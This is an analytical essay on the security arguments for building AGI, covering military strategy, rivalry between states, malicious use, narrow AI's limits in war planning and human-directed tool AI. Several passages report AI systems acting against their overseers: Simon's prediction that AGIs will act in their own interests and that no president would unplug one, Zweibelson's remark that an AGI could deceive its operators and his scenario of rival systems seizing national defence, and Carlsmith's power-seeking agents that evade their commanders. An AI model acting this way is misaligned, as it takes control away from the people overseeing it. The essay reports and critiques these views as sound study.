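# The security case for building AGI: strategic planning, rivalry between states, malicious use and miniature robots and aircraft

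## What is the security case for building AGI, and who makes it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that would match or exceed people across most cognitive tasks. The security case for building it is that states face military and security problems that more limited AI cannot solve, so they should build AGI, or will end up building it. Defence writers, military officers, entrepreneurs and AI developers have each made parts of this case, which covers strategic planning, rivalry between states, malicious use of AI, and very small robots and aircraft. Critics often accept the same facts but conclude that states should restrain AGI or keep AI out of some decisions.

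### The terms

Narrow AI is built or trained for one kind of task and cannot do other kinds without being rebuilt or retrained. Software that finds enemy tanks in satellite images, for example, could not plan a supply route. In *Warbots*, Emma Salisbury (2021) lists finding tanks in such images among the jobs that AI does well.

A general-purpose model can handle many kinds of task, but there is no agreement that it is AGI. A headquarters can use one large language model to translate an intercepted message, summarise a maintenance log and draft an order. Much of the older writing on security leaves out this category between narrow AI and AGI. *Singularity Race*, Kyle Hopkins's 2022 master's thesis at the US Army's staff college, described every existing application of AI as narrow.

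The phrase "artificial general intelligence" has military origins. Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) defined it as AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, reasons with general knowledge, and works "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a person. His examples included managing a mine, flying an aircraft, analysing intelligence and planning a battle. According to Red Hot Cyber's *The AGI Revolution*, researchers who thought they had coined the term learned around 2005 that Gubrud had used it first.

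Superintelligence is a system far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks, such as one that could out-plan a whole general staff. Since September 2026, US officials have also used the word for AI in general. Hopkins distinguishes superintelligence from AGI, but Ben Zweibelson's article *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Marine Corps University Press, 2026) treats them as the same thing. The distinction matters because a machine only as capable as a good staff officer might not do what Zweibelson expects of AGI.

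RAND's *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (2025) describes AI as a dual-use technology. A dual-use technology can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes, or both civilian and military ones. For instance, a model that finds flaws in software helps a navy repair its networks and helps an intruder break into them.

Military writers also sort decisions by level of war. At the tactical level a force tries to win an engagement, as when a drone crew chooses which of several vehicles to hit. At the operational level commanders run a campaign, for instance by timing air strikes, supply convoys and a ground advance to cut off a peninsula. At the strategic level a government chooses its political aims and the means to achieve them. It decides whether to fight for the peninsula, what to offer its allies and what peace to accept.

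### Where the strongest models stand in late 2026

In February 2026 Zweibelson could still cite scores of about 42 to 44 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of several thousand very hard questions, as a comfort to sceptics. Scores have since risen fast. ARC-AGI-3 tests models on puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored about half of one per cent, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In September the foundation reported, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, that OpenAI's flagship model scored 62.7 per cent on the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent on one with memory-handling features designed by OpenAI. The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputes that it is, as Expansión reported that month in *AGI has arrived*. The question is hard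 to settle partly because there is no agreed test for AGI and a score can depend heavily on the software around the model. Open-ended work is also harder to score than puzzles. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents running on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

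### Simon's early statement of the case

Charles Simon, who founded FutureAI and develops software for AGI research, set out most of the security case in a short opinion article for the news site Homeland Security Today. He expected AGI within a decade. He wrote that computers in a military setting would recommend strategies, propose weapons and assess rivals' weaknesses, and that their ability to balance many variables would make them "superior strategic decision-makers". He doubted that they would have absolute control over weapons, but thought it just as unlikely that leaders would make any significant decision without them.

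Simon worried more about manipulation. He warned that an AGI belonging to Russia, China, North Korea or Iran could sway opinion, disturb markets and attack weaker computers. He borrowed from nuclear deterrence and the US gun lobby to argue that "the best way to stop a bad AGI is with a good AGI". He concluded that the West should build AGI first rather than wait for narrow systems to "grow together" into a general one.

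Simon offered little evidence. His confidence about timing came partly from an estimate that the DNA defining the neocortex, the part of the brain used for thinking, may amount to only 7.5 megabytes, so an AGI program could be equally small. But that DNA only guides the brain's growth and doesn't contain what a person later learns, and Simon conceded that a three-year-old needs about twenty more years of learning. He also urged researchers to turn away from ever larger datasets, although using them is largely what led to the general-purpose models of 2026. His security argument could still be right despite both errors, because it depends only on AGI arriving by some route.

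The comparison with deterrence is a bigger problem. A nuclear arsenal prevents attacks by threatening retaliation, but it can't intercept them. A good AGI might work the same way, or it might find and fix the weaknesses that a bad AGI would exploit. Simon does not say which, but only the second would help against a terrorist group that does not fear retaliation.

Simon returned to the subject in December 2022 in *Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and national security*, published by TechTalks. He argued that leaders would follow AGI's advice, find that it worked, and defer to it more each time, until no president would want to unplug it. He also predicted that AGIs would soon act in their own interests instead of obeying people, which he considered good news because despots and terrorists would have little time to misuse them. But if AGIs stop obeying their owners that quickly, the West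 would also have little time to use them, and the good AGI would protect its builders only as long as it chose to.

Simon's two articles cover strategy, rivalry and malicious use, but not miniature robots and aircraft. No standard text appears to cover all four topics. *Cyber Nano and AGI Risks Decentralized Approaches to Reducing Risks* (2018) comes fairly close, but it treats cyberattack, nanotechnology and AGI as dangers to reduce. The following four arguments, drawn from several authors, make up the case.

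### Argument 1: strategy needs general reasoning

1. Strategy means choosing political aims and matching military, economic and diplomatic means to them, against opponents who adapt.
2. Narrow AI copes only with the kind of problem that its makers prepared it for, and strategic problems do not stay within one kind.
3. A state whose AI could reason across all these fields would make better strategic decisions than its rivals.

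Conclusion: a state that wants the best strategic decisions has a reason to build AGI.

Simon holds this view. Salisbury, reviewing Kenneth Payne's book *I, Warbot*, agrees about the limits of narrow AI but concludes that armed forces should use AI in tactics, where it adds value, and leave strategy to people. So the weakness of narrow AI does not by itself justify building AGI. The argument also leaves out general-purpose models. If military staff can plan well enough with a good language model, narrow AI's failure at grand strategy is not a reason to build AGI.

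### Argument 2: a rival may get AGI first

1. A hostile state could build AGI within the period for which governments now plan.
2. The first state to have it would gain a lead that others could not close.
3. Living under that lead would be worse than the risks of building AGI oneself.

Conclusion: a state that can build AGI should try to be first.

This strand has the most prominent advocates. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) wrote in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence would give a decisive economic and military advantage. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quoted his forecast that it would become the most important US defence project, and noted that he invests in AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the general position the "dominance doctrine". According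 to the paper, the doctrine holds that AI that does AI research will turn a small lead into a growing one, and that the leader will then use that lead to build weapons and defences that rivals cannot match. The paper's list of these weapons and defences draws partly on RAND's *AGI's Five Hard National Security Problems*. The doctrine also assumes that the people who build superintelligence can control it.

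Hopkins makes the same assumption in his thesis, a planning exercise that could easily be mistaken for a forecast. He supposed that an adversary of the United States would develop AGI by 2035 and superintelligence by 2040, keep it to itself and control it fully. He chose these assumptions because they seemed to carry the greatest risk, which is a sensible way to look for weak points in American defences but is not evidence that events will go that way. Erin Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, expects a much less abrupt change. She compares AGI with earlier innovations that do not work by physical force, and thinks it will add to the existing security landscape.

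### Argument 3: malicious users will have strong AI, so defenders need stronger AI

1. Terrorists, criminals and rogue governments will get hold of very capable AI.
2. Defenders with weaker AI will not be able to stop the attacks that it makes possible.
3. Responsible states will have stronger AI in time only if they build it.

Conclusion: responsible states should build AGI for defence.

Simon's TechTalks article names the Islamic State group, the Taliban and al-Shabaab as possible owners of an AGI. Zweibelson writes that no one could stop AGI in evil hands without AGI of their own "as a defense or deterrence". The experts in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also take the spread of destructive capability seriously. They debate whether this would be AGI's main effect or whether AGI would instead upset the nuclear balance.

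The argument depends heavily on where the attackers get their AI. A small group is more likely to steal or copy an AGI than to build one, in which case the threat would come from the defenders' own project. Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that American laboratories would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. If the attackers have only ordinary general-purpose models, the argument supports better defensive tools and restricted access, but it does not clearly support building AGI.

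### Argument 4: very small machines bring threats and uses that only general systems can handle

1. Miniature robots and aircraft, from microscopic size up to about 100 grams, will let their owners spy, sabotage and kill in places that present defences do not cover, and will also have valuable uses in defence and rescue.
2. Large numbers of such machines will meet situations that their designers did not foresee, faster than people can direct them.
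3. Narrow AI cannot deal with unforeseen situations of this kind, whether it is running the machines or hunting them.

Conclusion: a state that wants to use such machines, or defend itself against them, has a reason to build AGI.

The argument that AGI is needed to counter miniature robots and aircraft has the fewest open supporters. Gubrud imagined an attacker slipping sabotage devices the size of tiny insects into another country and using them to disable its weapons at a chosen moment. He also imagined AI that could run a whole war machine, but he did not claim that countering the devices would require it. Amadori and colleagues include massive, tightly coordinated drone swarms in the capabilities they collect from the dominance literature, but as something advanced AI would give its owner rather than a threat it would counter. To turn this into a reason for building AGI, an advocate would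 have to show that narrow AI would not be enough, and none of these authors tries to.

### Zweibelson's military version

Zweibelson borrows a comparison from Aschenbrenner in which present AI is the atomic bomb and AGI is the hydrogen bomb. The atomic bombs of 1945 did what had previously taken waves of bombers, while the hydrogen bomb, seven years later, had more destructive force than all the bombs of the Second World War combined. To explain the jump to AGI, he imagines a system that writes a doctoral dissertation in a month, copies itself a thousand times and uses the findings to improve itself. He wants the "Free World" to win the race, protect its secrets and restrict China's access to advanced chips. He thinks a lead of three to six months might be too short, but one or two years could leave time to proceed more carefully.

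He also gives strong reasons to fear winning the race. A nuclear weapon does only what its makers designed it to do, but an AGI could change its goals or deceive its operators. A state that saw a rival close to AGI might even launch a nuclear attack before the rival succeeded. In the fictional scenario that opens the article, the United States reaches AGI before China and enjoys several years of enormous prosperity. Then the American system takes control of national defence, the Chinese system responds, and within hours the two have set humanity back to the seventeenth century.

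All of this consists of analogies and scenarios, as Zweibelson partly acknowledges when he calls the dissertation example hypothetical. The example also assumes that only a shortage of ideas limits scientific and military progress. Even with a thousand dissertations on missile defence, progress would still depend on the availability of test ranges and factories.

### A reason to build and a pressure to build

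Writers on this subject often conflate the claim that security gives states a good reason to build AGI with the claim that security pressures will cause states to build it. Either claim could be true without the other, because governments can act under pressure without a good reason and can fail to act when they have one.

Gubrud thought it implausible that any country would gain a huge one-sided lead in advanced nanotechnology, and he extended most of his analysis to AGI. But he thought rivals would fear such a lead, and he considered that fear the most compelling reason to expect an arms race. He wanted arms control with intrusive verification, a ban on weapons in orbit and, eventually, an integrated international security system, and did not recommend joining the race. Daniel McIntosh (2010), in *The Transhuman Security Dilemma*, described a similar mechanism for AI and several other technologies.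 The rational fear of falling behind a possible adversary produces a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Both states can end up in more danger than when they started, even if each acts sensibly at every step.

Simon writes that AGIs are inevitable and will come soon, so the West must put great effort into building them. This argument has some force, because abstaining achieves less if others will go ahead anyway. But it depends on building AGI leaving the West safer than its other options would, such as an enforceable agreement or defences that stop short of AGI. The prediction can also help make itself true, since a government that races because it believes the race is unavoidable gives its rivals evidence that they should race too.

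In his article, Zweibelson tells democracies to win the race to build AGI, but he also warns that fear of a Chinese victory could push them into risks they would otherwise refuse. He notes that the prospect of profit pushes companies the same way.

Budgets, official orders and the conduct of companies can show whether security fears are driving states towards AGI. Such evidence can easily be mistaken for evidence that states are right to build it. A crash programme in Washington or Beijing would confirm that the pressure is real, but the people running it could still be making a mistake.

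## Why might narrow AI be inadequate for strategic planning?

Narrow AI has beaten the best human players at chess and Go, but military writers disagree about what those wins mean for war. That depends on how the programs learned to play and whether strategy offers anything similar to learn from.

### How AlphaGo and AlphaStar learned

Engineers often describe a game as a Markov decision process, a model with four parts: the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one situation to another, and a reward. The program looks for a policy, or rule for choosing an action in every situation, that maximizes the expected total reward. In Go, the reward is zero until the game ends, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. *Reinforcement Learning for decision support in defense and security*, a systematic review, lists the same kind of model among the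 tools that could recommend a course of action, or candidate military plan.

David Silver and colleagues at Google DeepMind described AlphaGo in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016). They first trained a neural network to predict strong players' moves, using about 30 million positions from their games. The network then played against earlier versions of itself, and the training favoured moves that led to wins. Another network learned to estimate who would win from a position alone. During a match, AlphaGo picked out a few promising moves, looked ahead from each and evaluated the resulting positions. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

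StarCraft II is a computer war game that works somewhat like a battle. Players gather resources and build armies in real time, and each sees only the parts of the map near their own units. Oriol Vinyals and colleagues trained AlphaStar to play it, first on recordings of human games and then in a league of competing agents (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, 2019). Some of those agents only looked for weaknesses in the others, which stopped the main agents from relying on tricks that work against only one kind of opponent. AlphaStar finished above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players.

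Game-playing programs such as AlphaGo had fixed rules, an undisputed score and a simulator that exactly reproduced the game. What AlphaGo learned from millions of easily run simulated games therefore applied to its real matches.

Go has about 10^170 legal positions, far too many for any computer to check. AlphaGo won because it had learned which few moves were worth considering, which is fairly close to what people call a player's intuition. Some military writers misdescribe this. Salisbury says that the winning programs used "brute force" to probe every possible outcome, and George Galdorisi and Sam Tangredi say much the same in a passage of their book that appears in RockyMountainNavy's *Book Shelf 24-19 OODDA Flux and the Algorithms of Armageddon* (2024). The usual complaint that computers only calculate is a poor reason to keep them out of strategy. A better reason is that AlphaGo needed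 an enormous amount of practice at the exact game it was going to play.

Even extensive practice can leave gaps in a narrow AI's abilities. In 2023 an amateur beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, by building a large loop of stones while distracting it in the corner of the board, according to an article in Military Strategy Magazine. The journalist Richard Waters reported that another computer program had found the weakness first. In the AlphaDogfight trials, an AI pilot beat a human F-16 pilot in simulated combat, but the political scientists Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay doubted the trials' value as evidence because the AI had grown so used to complex threats that a simpler one fooled it.

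### What strategy lacks

A government at war has no agreed measure of success. In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, Johnson (2022) gives examples of the questions it faces, such as which interests are worth soldiers' lives, when to seek peace instead of escalating, and what to do if its allies see things differently. Two ministers can read the same intelligence report and answer these questions differently without either having made a mistake. Planners could give a machine a substitute measure, such as ships sunk or territory held, but it would then pursue that number whether or not doing so served the war's political purpose. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* retells a story by the historian James Willbanks about Pentagon officials who, in 1967, fed a computer everything they could count, including ships, tanks, machine guns and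 ammunition. None of those totals measured how long North Vietnam was willing to fight.

Opponents in war also change the rules. Galdorisi and Tangredi ask what a chess program would do if its opponent brought out a checkerboard in the middle of the game. AlphaStar's league prepared it for people who played StarCraft in odd ways, but none of them could act outside the game, such as by cutting off its electricity or offering it a peace treaty. For the same reason, AlphaStar's success with a partly hidden map doesn't carry over easily to war. A StarCraft player may not know where the enemy's units are but knows every type of unit the enemy could have, while a general may face a weapon, an ally or a legal claim that nobody anticipated.

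Narrow AI also has few wars to learn from. Even a generous list of modern naval blockades would include only dozens, involving different ships, laws and economies. Johnson notes that in a nuclear crisis, an AI would have to rely on simulations to predict how an adversary would react, because there is hardly any real data.

Nobody has a simulator of war that planners trust in the way DeepMind could trust a simulated Go board. Modern War Institute's *AI's Not to Reason Why Because We Don't Know If It Can* compares the problem with weather forecasting, where models of a purely physical system still fall short. Engineers can simulate some parts of war well. In the early 1990s, for example, the US research agency DARPA recreated 73 Easting, a tank battle of the 1991 Gulf War, in a detailed simulation. But a good model of how tanks fight does not predict whether the government that owns them will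 give in. If the simulator gets the opponent's reactions wrong, a system trained on it will learn the same mistake however many trials it runs, and it may learn strategies that work only because of the simulator's errors.

A state may still use a model it cannot test. In 1979, according to Salisbury, Soviet officials turned to a KGB computer model called VRYAN, which processed more than 40,000 metrics to warn of an American nuclear strike. They could not check its warnings against past cases, because no nuclear power had ever launched a nuclear strike on another.

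Software may still be able to model strategy. In *Strategic Theory and the Logic of Computational Modeling*, Elkus (2015) thought that computational models could transform strategy as they had other fields, but only if they could express strategy's core concepts and questions. He saw the failure of earlier attempts as a reason to try different assumptions.

### An example: responding to a blockade

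Suppose that a large state declares that its navy will search all ships bound for a neighbouring island, and then turns back the gas tankers. The island burns 50,000 tonnes of gas a day and has 600,000 tonnes in store. An allied government has to decide what to do. (The figures are invented.)

Narrow systems can do much of the arithmetic. With no deliveries, the gas lasts 12 days. If the allies escort one convoy of four tankers a week, each carrying 70,000 tonnes, the island receives 280,000 tonnes a week and burns 350,000, so its store lasts about eight and a half weeks. If the island cuts its use by a fifth, it burns only 280,000 tonnes a week, which the convoys can supply indefinitely. A routing program can add weather, ship speeds and the number of berths, and can redo the plan within seconds when a tanker breaks down.

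| Sub-task | Can a narrow system do it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Routing the convoys | Yes | The map, speeds and berths are known, and planners can measure delay |
| Planning fuel, ammunition and repairs | Mostly | The sums are standard, but combat makes demand uncertain |
| Sensor fusion: combining radar, radio and satellite data into one picture | Yes, with checks | There are many past examples, but the enemy will try to deceive the sensors |
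| Predicting whether the blockading navy will fire on an escort | Not reliably | There are few comparable cases, and the navy will react to what the allies do |
| Working out what the blockading state wants | No | Several explanations fit the same evidence |
| Devising a new option, such as inspections by a neutral country | No | The option was not among the actions that the designers listed |
| Deciding what risks and concessions to accept | No | There is no agreed score |

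Military sources broadly support the upper rows. The Defence Horizon Journal's *AI In The Line Of Fire* says that systems with fixed rules suit structured work such as route guidance and logistics. Writing for the Modern War Institute, William Barry and Aaron Wilcox of the US Army War College consider an infantry brigade moving from an airport to an objective in difficult terrain. They estimate that a talented planner would need several hours to work out the time, fuel and ammunition, while a suitable AI system would need seconds. But sensor systems remain easy to trick. The article in Military Strategy Magazine also reports that US marines got past a DARPA system designed to detect human movement by doing somersaults and hiding under cardboard boxes.

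Suppose that on the ninth day the blockading state announces that tankers may pass if their captains accept its customs papers. The convoy program still finds the best way to deliver gas under escort, but that may no longer be the problem the allies need to solve. The offer could be a face-saving retreat, or it could be what the state wanted from the start, since every captain who signs the papers strengthens its claim to rule the island. The allies can't tell from shipping data which explanation is right, and their response depends on it.

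### Hunter and Bowen: command needs abduction

Choosing between such explanations is abduction, which means reasoning from incomplete evidence to the best available explanation. Abduction is central to the case against AI in command made by Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen of the University of Leicester. Their 2023 paper, *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General*, argues that predictions of AI making command decisions, or even assisting with them, are "dangerously wrong".

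Abduction differs from deduction and induction. Deduction works out what must follow from what is known. If every tanker needs a deep berth and the island has two, no more than two tankers can unload at once. Induction generalises from past cases. If the neighbour's last 20 naval exercises ended within a fortnight, the next one probably will too. But if this time the navy has also called up reservists and moved blood supplies to the coast, an officer who concludes that this is not an exercise is using abduction.

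Hunter and Bowen argue that commanders in war need abduction because they must act on incomplete evidence about situations that have not occurred before in the same form. Machine learning, which they equate with narrow AI, performs induction by finding patterns in past data and projecting them forward. In their view, improving induction does not turn it into abduction, so more data and computing power cannot close the gap. Records of 2,000 exercises instead of 20 would give a more precise estimate of how long exercises last, but would not suggest that the current exercise is the start of a war.

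They also think a commander has to know which kind of reasoning a situation calls for. Barry and Wilcox quote their view that this kind of judgement "is something AI technologies cannot do". *Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, also argues for abduction in intelligence analysis.

The conclusion covers tactics as well as strategy, so it goes further than most sceptics. Adam Aycock and William Glenney argued that "AlphaGo ain't warfare, and it ain't strategy", but seemed to accept that AI had some tactical sense. Hunter and Bowen reply that this view is not pessimistic enough, because it leaves out the logical basis of the machine's decisions.

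They say the biggest hurdle is that some problems are undecidable, which means no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. Alex Churchill and colleagues proved in 2019 that the card game Magic: The Gathering can represent any computation, so no algorithm can always work out who will win. If that is true of a card game, it is hard to see how an algorithm could solve war. But the proof only rules out a method that never fails. Human commanders don't have such a method either, and an adviser can be very useful while sometimes being wrong.

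### Salisbury and Johnson: where should people stay in charge?

Salisbury uses a different argument to reach her milder conclusion that AI belongs in tactics but not in strategy. Following Payne, she uses the philosopher Margaret Boden's three types of creativity. Exploratory creativity searches a known space of possibilities, and machines are excellent at it. Combinatorial creativity joins existing ideas in new ways, which she thinks machines only appear to do. Transformational creativity, which she thinks is entirely beyond AI, changes the space itself, as a diplomat might by proposing neutral inspections when everyone else is arguing about convoys.

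The boundary between tactics and strategy is less clear than she suggests. One rule Payne proposes for a "warbot" is that it should understand its commander's intentions and work creatively to achieve them. A drone would need some grasp of the mission's purpose to do this, so even good tactical machines may need more than narrow AI.

Johnson gives another reason to doubt that tactics can be separated from strategy. He builds on the OODA loop, the US Air Force officer John Boyd's description of decision-making as a repeating cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Johnson stresses orientation, in which people make sense of what they have observed by drawing on experience, culture and new information. He argues that armed forces miss its importance when they conclude, as they often do, that the side with the faster loop wins. A machine can observe and act faster, but if it misinterprets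 the situation, it will only act on the mistake sooner.

Like Hunter and Bowen, he thinks that people can reason abductively in novel situations and machines cannot. He adds that people can reflect on their own thinking and use rules of thumb from experience, which often produce biases but allow quick judgements under stress. He accepts that AI can help with satellite navigation, logistics and sorting intelligence. His main worry is how a tired officer will respond to its output. The machine is meant to predict and leave the judgement to the person, but people tend to defer to machines more when a task is stressful and time is short, a tendency known as automation bias. What the machine leaves out also influences their judgement. A tactical recommendation to fire on one patrol boat could then start a war that no political leader had chosen.

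Johnson also shows that disputes over values arise well below the level of grand strategy. NATO's transformation command has worked with a team at Johns Hopkins University on a "digital triage assistant" to help decide which casualties to treat first. The system can learn from data on injuries and survival, but those data do not determine whether a badly hurt civilian should come before a less badly hurt soldier, or who is responsible if the ranking contributes to a death.

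Some of his descriptions of AI are too dismissive. He calls the environments of systems such as AlphaStar static and without feedback, although StarCraft opponents react continuously. He describes the faults of machine learning as structural rather than as bugs to patch, but bases this strong claim largely on systems from before 2022. His point about automation bias doesn't depend on either claim, and the bias could become more serious as systems improve and officers find fewer reasons to check them.

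All these authors accept that narrow AI falls short in strategy, as the case for AGI requires, but they conclude that people should keep command. To justify building AGI, an advocate must also show that it is possible and that it would plan better than people who have good narrow tools. Hunter and Bowen reject the claim that it is possible. Citing the computer scientist Erik Larson, they write that general AI exists only in science fiction and that no known research programme could lead to it. Johnson's and Salisbury's objections would still partly apply if AGI were built, because they think that ethics, emotion and moral leadership belong in decisions about war.

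A stronger version of the premise would rule out AGI altogether. The article in Military Strategy Magazine describes the computer scientist J. Mark Bishop's view that computation can never produce understanding, so AI will always be liable to foolish and possibly catastrophic mistakes. Bishop draws on John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. The article takes no position on Bishop's argument, but warns strategists that long-term plans for AI may assume something impossible. If Bishop is right, the failure of narrow AI gives no reason to build AGI, since AGI could not exist. However, the person in Searle's room gives good answers, so the thought experiment does not by itself show that a machine without understanding would plan badly.

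### Does the argument reach general-purpose models?

General-purpose models are built with machine learning, so if Hunter and Bowen's argument applies to any AI system, it applies to them. Barry and Wilcox explicitly apply it to these models in their Modern War Institute article, where they say that generative AI can reason inductively but not abductively, and that its design will inhibit novel recommendations in unforeseen circumstances. They cite Barry's "bounded novelty theorem" as showing that such systems are unreliable and inconsistent.

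The weak point in this argument is the inference from how a system learned to what it can do. A language model learns by predicting text, which is induction on a vast scale. But the text includes detective stories, medical case notes, scientific papers and military histories, in which people look for the best explanation of odd facts. To predict such text well, a model may have had to learn something about how those explanations work. Unreliability doesn't show that a model can't form hypotheses either, since human analysts are often inconsistent and still form them.

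Squishy Computer's essay *LLMs for theory-building* breaks theory-building into steps that are easier to test. Someone notices something that conflicts with their picture of the world, thinks of a mechanism that would explain it, works out what else would be true if the explanation held, and then checks. The essay gives debugging as an example of work that needs abduction. Coding agents based on language models now go through much the same steps when a program fails. They suggest a cause, test it, and try another explanation if the result doesn't fit.

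The ARC-AGI-3 puzzles are a more controlled test, because they come without instructions and the player must discover the rules and the goal. GPT-6 Astra's high score is hard to reconcile with the claim that machine learning cannot form and test hypotheses. A defender of Hunter and Bowen could reply that this isn't real abduction, only a search through patterns that resemble it. But then the argument can no longer be used to predict what the machine will fail to do, and a commander mostly cares whether the explanation is right.

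So the argument probably doesn't prove impossibility, but it does point to a serious difficulty. A system can easily check its guesses when it debugs code or solves puzzles, and strategic guesses can be much harder to check. A coding agent can run a test a hundred times in a morning. The allies in the blockade example might be able to test their theory of the neighbour's intentions only by sending a destroyer into the inspection zone, and they could do that only once. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested on real research failed, which suggests that success on well-defined work doesn't guarantee good judgement on open questions. War games test the same abilities in conditions closer to military use, though they too are simulations.

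AGI would face the same difficulties, because disputed aims, opponents who change the rules, scarce cases and untrusted simulators are features of war. A more general machine might cope with them as people do, by bringing knowledge of history, law, economics and human behaviour to a case that resembles no earlier one. That is a real advantage over AlphaStar but a much smaller one over experienced military planners, and it gives no reason to expect AGI to master strategy as AlphaGo mastered Go.

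### Many specialised tools under human direction

A state might get most of the benefit by combining many specialised systems under human direction. In the blockade, one system would route ships, another would fuse sensor data and another would estimate fuel use. Staff officers would decide which questions to put to each, notice when the situation had changed and present choices to ministers.

Eric Drexler developed this idea most fully in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He proposed that highly advanced AI could consist of "comprehensive AI services", a large and growing set of systems that each perform a bounded task. The development of new services would also be automated. The collection could then have general abilities without containing a single agent that pursued its own goals. A government that wanted a plan could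 ask several systems for proposals, ask others to criticise them, and then choose for itself. Drexler also argued that developers could optimise advice for its results without optimising it to win acceptance, which is directly relevant to the fear of a persuasive machine adviser.

His proposal partly answers the complaint that narrow systems can't adapt, because it makes replacements quick to build. If the blockading navy changed its search pattern, the allies could have a new routing model within hours. Speed helps less with the customs papers, because there is little data for training a service to interpret a unique political offer. That job would fall to people or to a service with much broader knowledge. A collection that included this broader service would be closer to a general-purpose model with specialised helpers than to a set of narrow programs.

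Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, accepts powerful tools but opposes AGI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would prevent developers from building systems that combine all three, and would encourage "Tool AI" that people can control. Under his proposal, an allied government could use a system with broad knowledge and strong reasoning to study the blockade, as long as the system did not act independently. Evidence that narrow AI is inadequate therefore does little to weaken his position, because he would also allow broader systems. His critics need to show that a system without that autonomy would be worse at strategic planning.

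Barry and Wilcox recommend the same division of labour for the military, with people directing "hybrid" systems at every level of war. These systems combine generative AI with symbolic AI, which follows explicit rules. Another Army War College publication, *From Reliability to Fit*, suggests how to judge such an arrangement. Testing a model's reliability in isolation works fairly well when the model classifies objects or summarises information. When the model generates plans or predicts an enemy's behaviour, it is more important to test whether the people and machines together can understand a changing situation and adapt to it.

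Human direction can easily become a formality. In *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security*, participants consistently distinguished AI as a decision aid from AI as a decision-maker, but a busy headquarters can move from one to the other without anyone choosing to. Barry and Wilcox call this "minotaur drift", after the mythical creature with an animal's head on a human body. Their example is Lavender, an Israeli system that supplied targets in Gaza. It was supposed to operate under deliberate human oversight, but they say people came to use it to offload decisions. They also cite a Microsoft-funded survey of 319 knowledge workers in which generative AI shifted people's thinking from solving problems towards checking and integrating answers. Staff who have stopped practising strategy may not notice when an AI tool's output addresses the wrong question.

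### Why states may still want agents that plan

Someone has to divide the problem among the narrow AI tools, combine their answers and revise the plan as events change. People can do this for a blockade that develops over weeks, but they may struggle if thousands of drones, cyber operations and electronic attacks interact within minutes. Another article in War on the Rocks argues that, for this reason, the United States needs advanced AI to shape command decisions at the operational and strategic levels. It concedes that the most decisive recommendations may often be beyond human understanding, so commanders would in effect become agents of the machine.

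Commercial developers are moving in a similar direction, towards products that do more than advise. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues note in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that AI developers have begun advertising decision support systems that both analyse battlefield data and act on it.

Joe Carlsmith explained why planning agents are generally attractive in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He considered systems with three properties. They outperform the best people at tasks that bring significant power, including military and political strategy. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. They also have strategic awareness, meaning that their models represent with reasonable accuracy what the systems could do by gaining or keeping power.

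Carlsmith expected strong incentives to build such systems, mainly because many valuable tasks seem to require or benefit greatly from planning and strategic awareness. In the blockade, a routing tool could find the quickest path for a convoy, but a planning agent could notice that the convoy would arrive during the neighbour's party congress, predict that its leaders would then find it harder to back down, and delay the ships by a week. Developers might also find that training one capable agent is easier than designing many separate tools, or that planning and strategic awareness appear in sophisticated systems without anyone aiming for them.

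He put the probability of strong incentives at 80 per cent, assuming such systems became feasible by 2070, which left a substantial chance that less agent-like systems would be enough. He also discussed the usefulness of planning agents as part of an argument that they could be dangerous. An agent that understands how power works can see that more power would help it achieve almost any objective, including one that its designers specified badly. If the allies gave such an agent control of their response to the blockade, the abilities that helped it outmanoeuvre the neighbour's navy would also help it evade its own commanders' control.

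## How well do today's general-purpose models plan and decide in war games and on military staffs?

General-purpose models can write an orderly campaign plan and give plausible reasons for a move in a crisis. Researchers have tested their choices by having them play through simulated crises over many turns and by asking them thousands of multiple-choice questions. Military staffs have tried them in exercises and in real planning. In these trials the models drafted quickly and reasoned about their opponents, but their choices often depended on the deadline, the wording of the question or chance.

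### A nuclear crisis played by models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play two-player games as the leaders of invented nuclear powers. Payne, of King's College London, also wrote *I, Warbot*, the book that Salisbury reviewed. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two powers loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a larger army.

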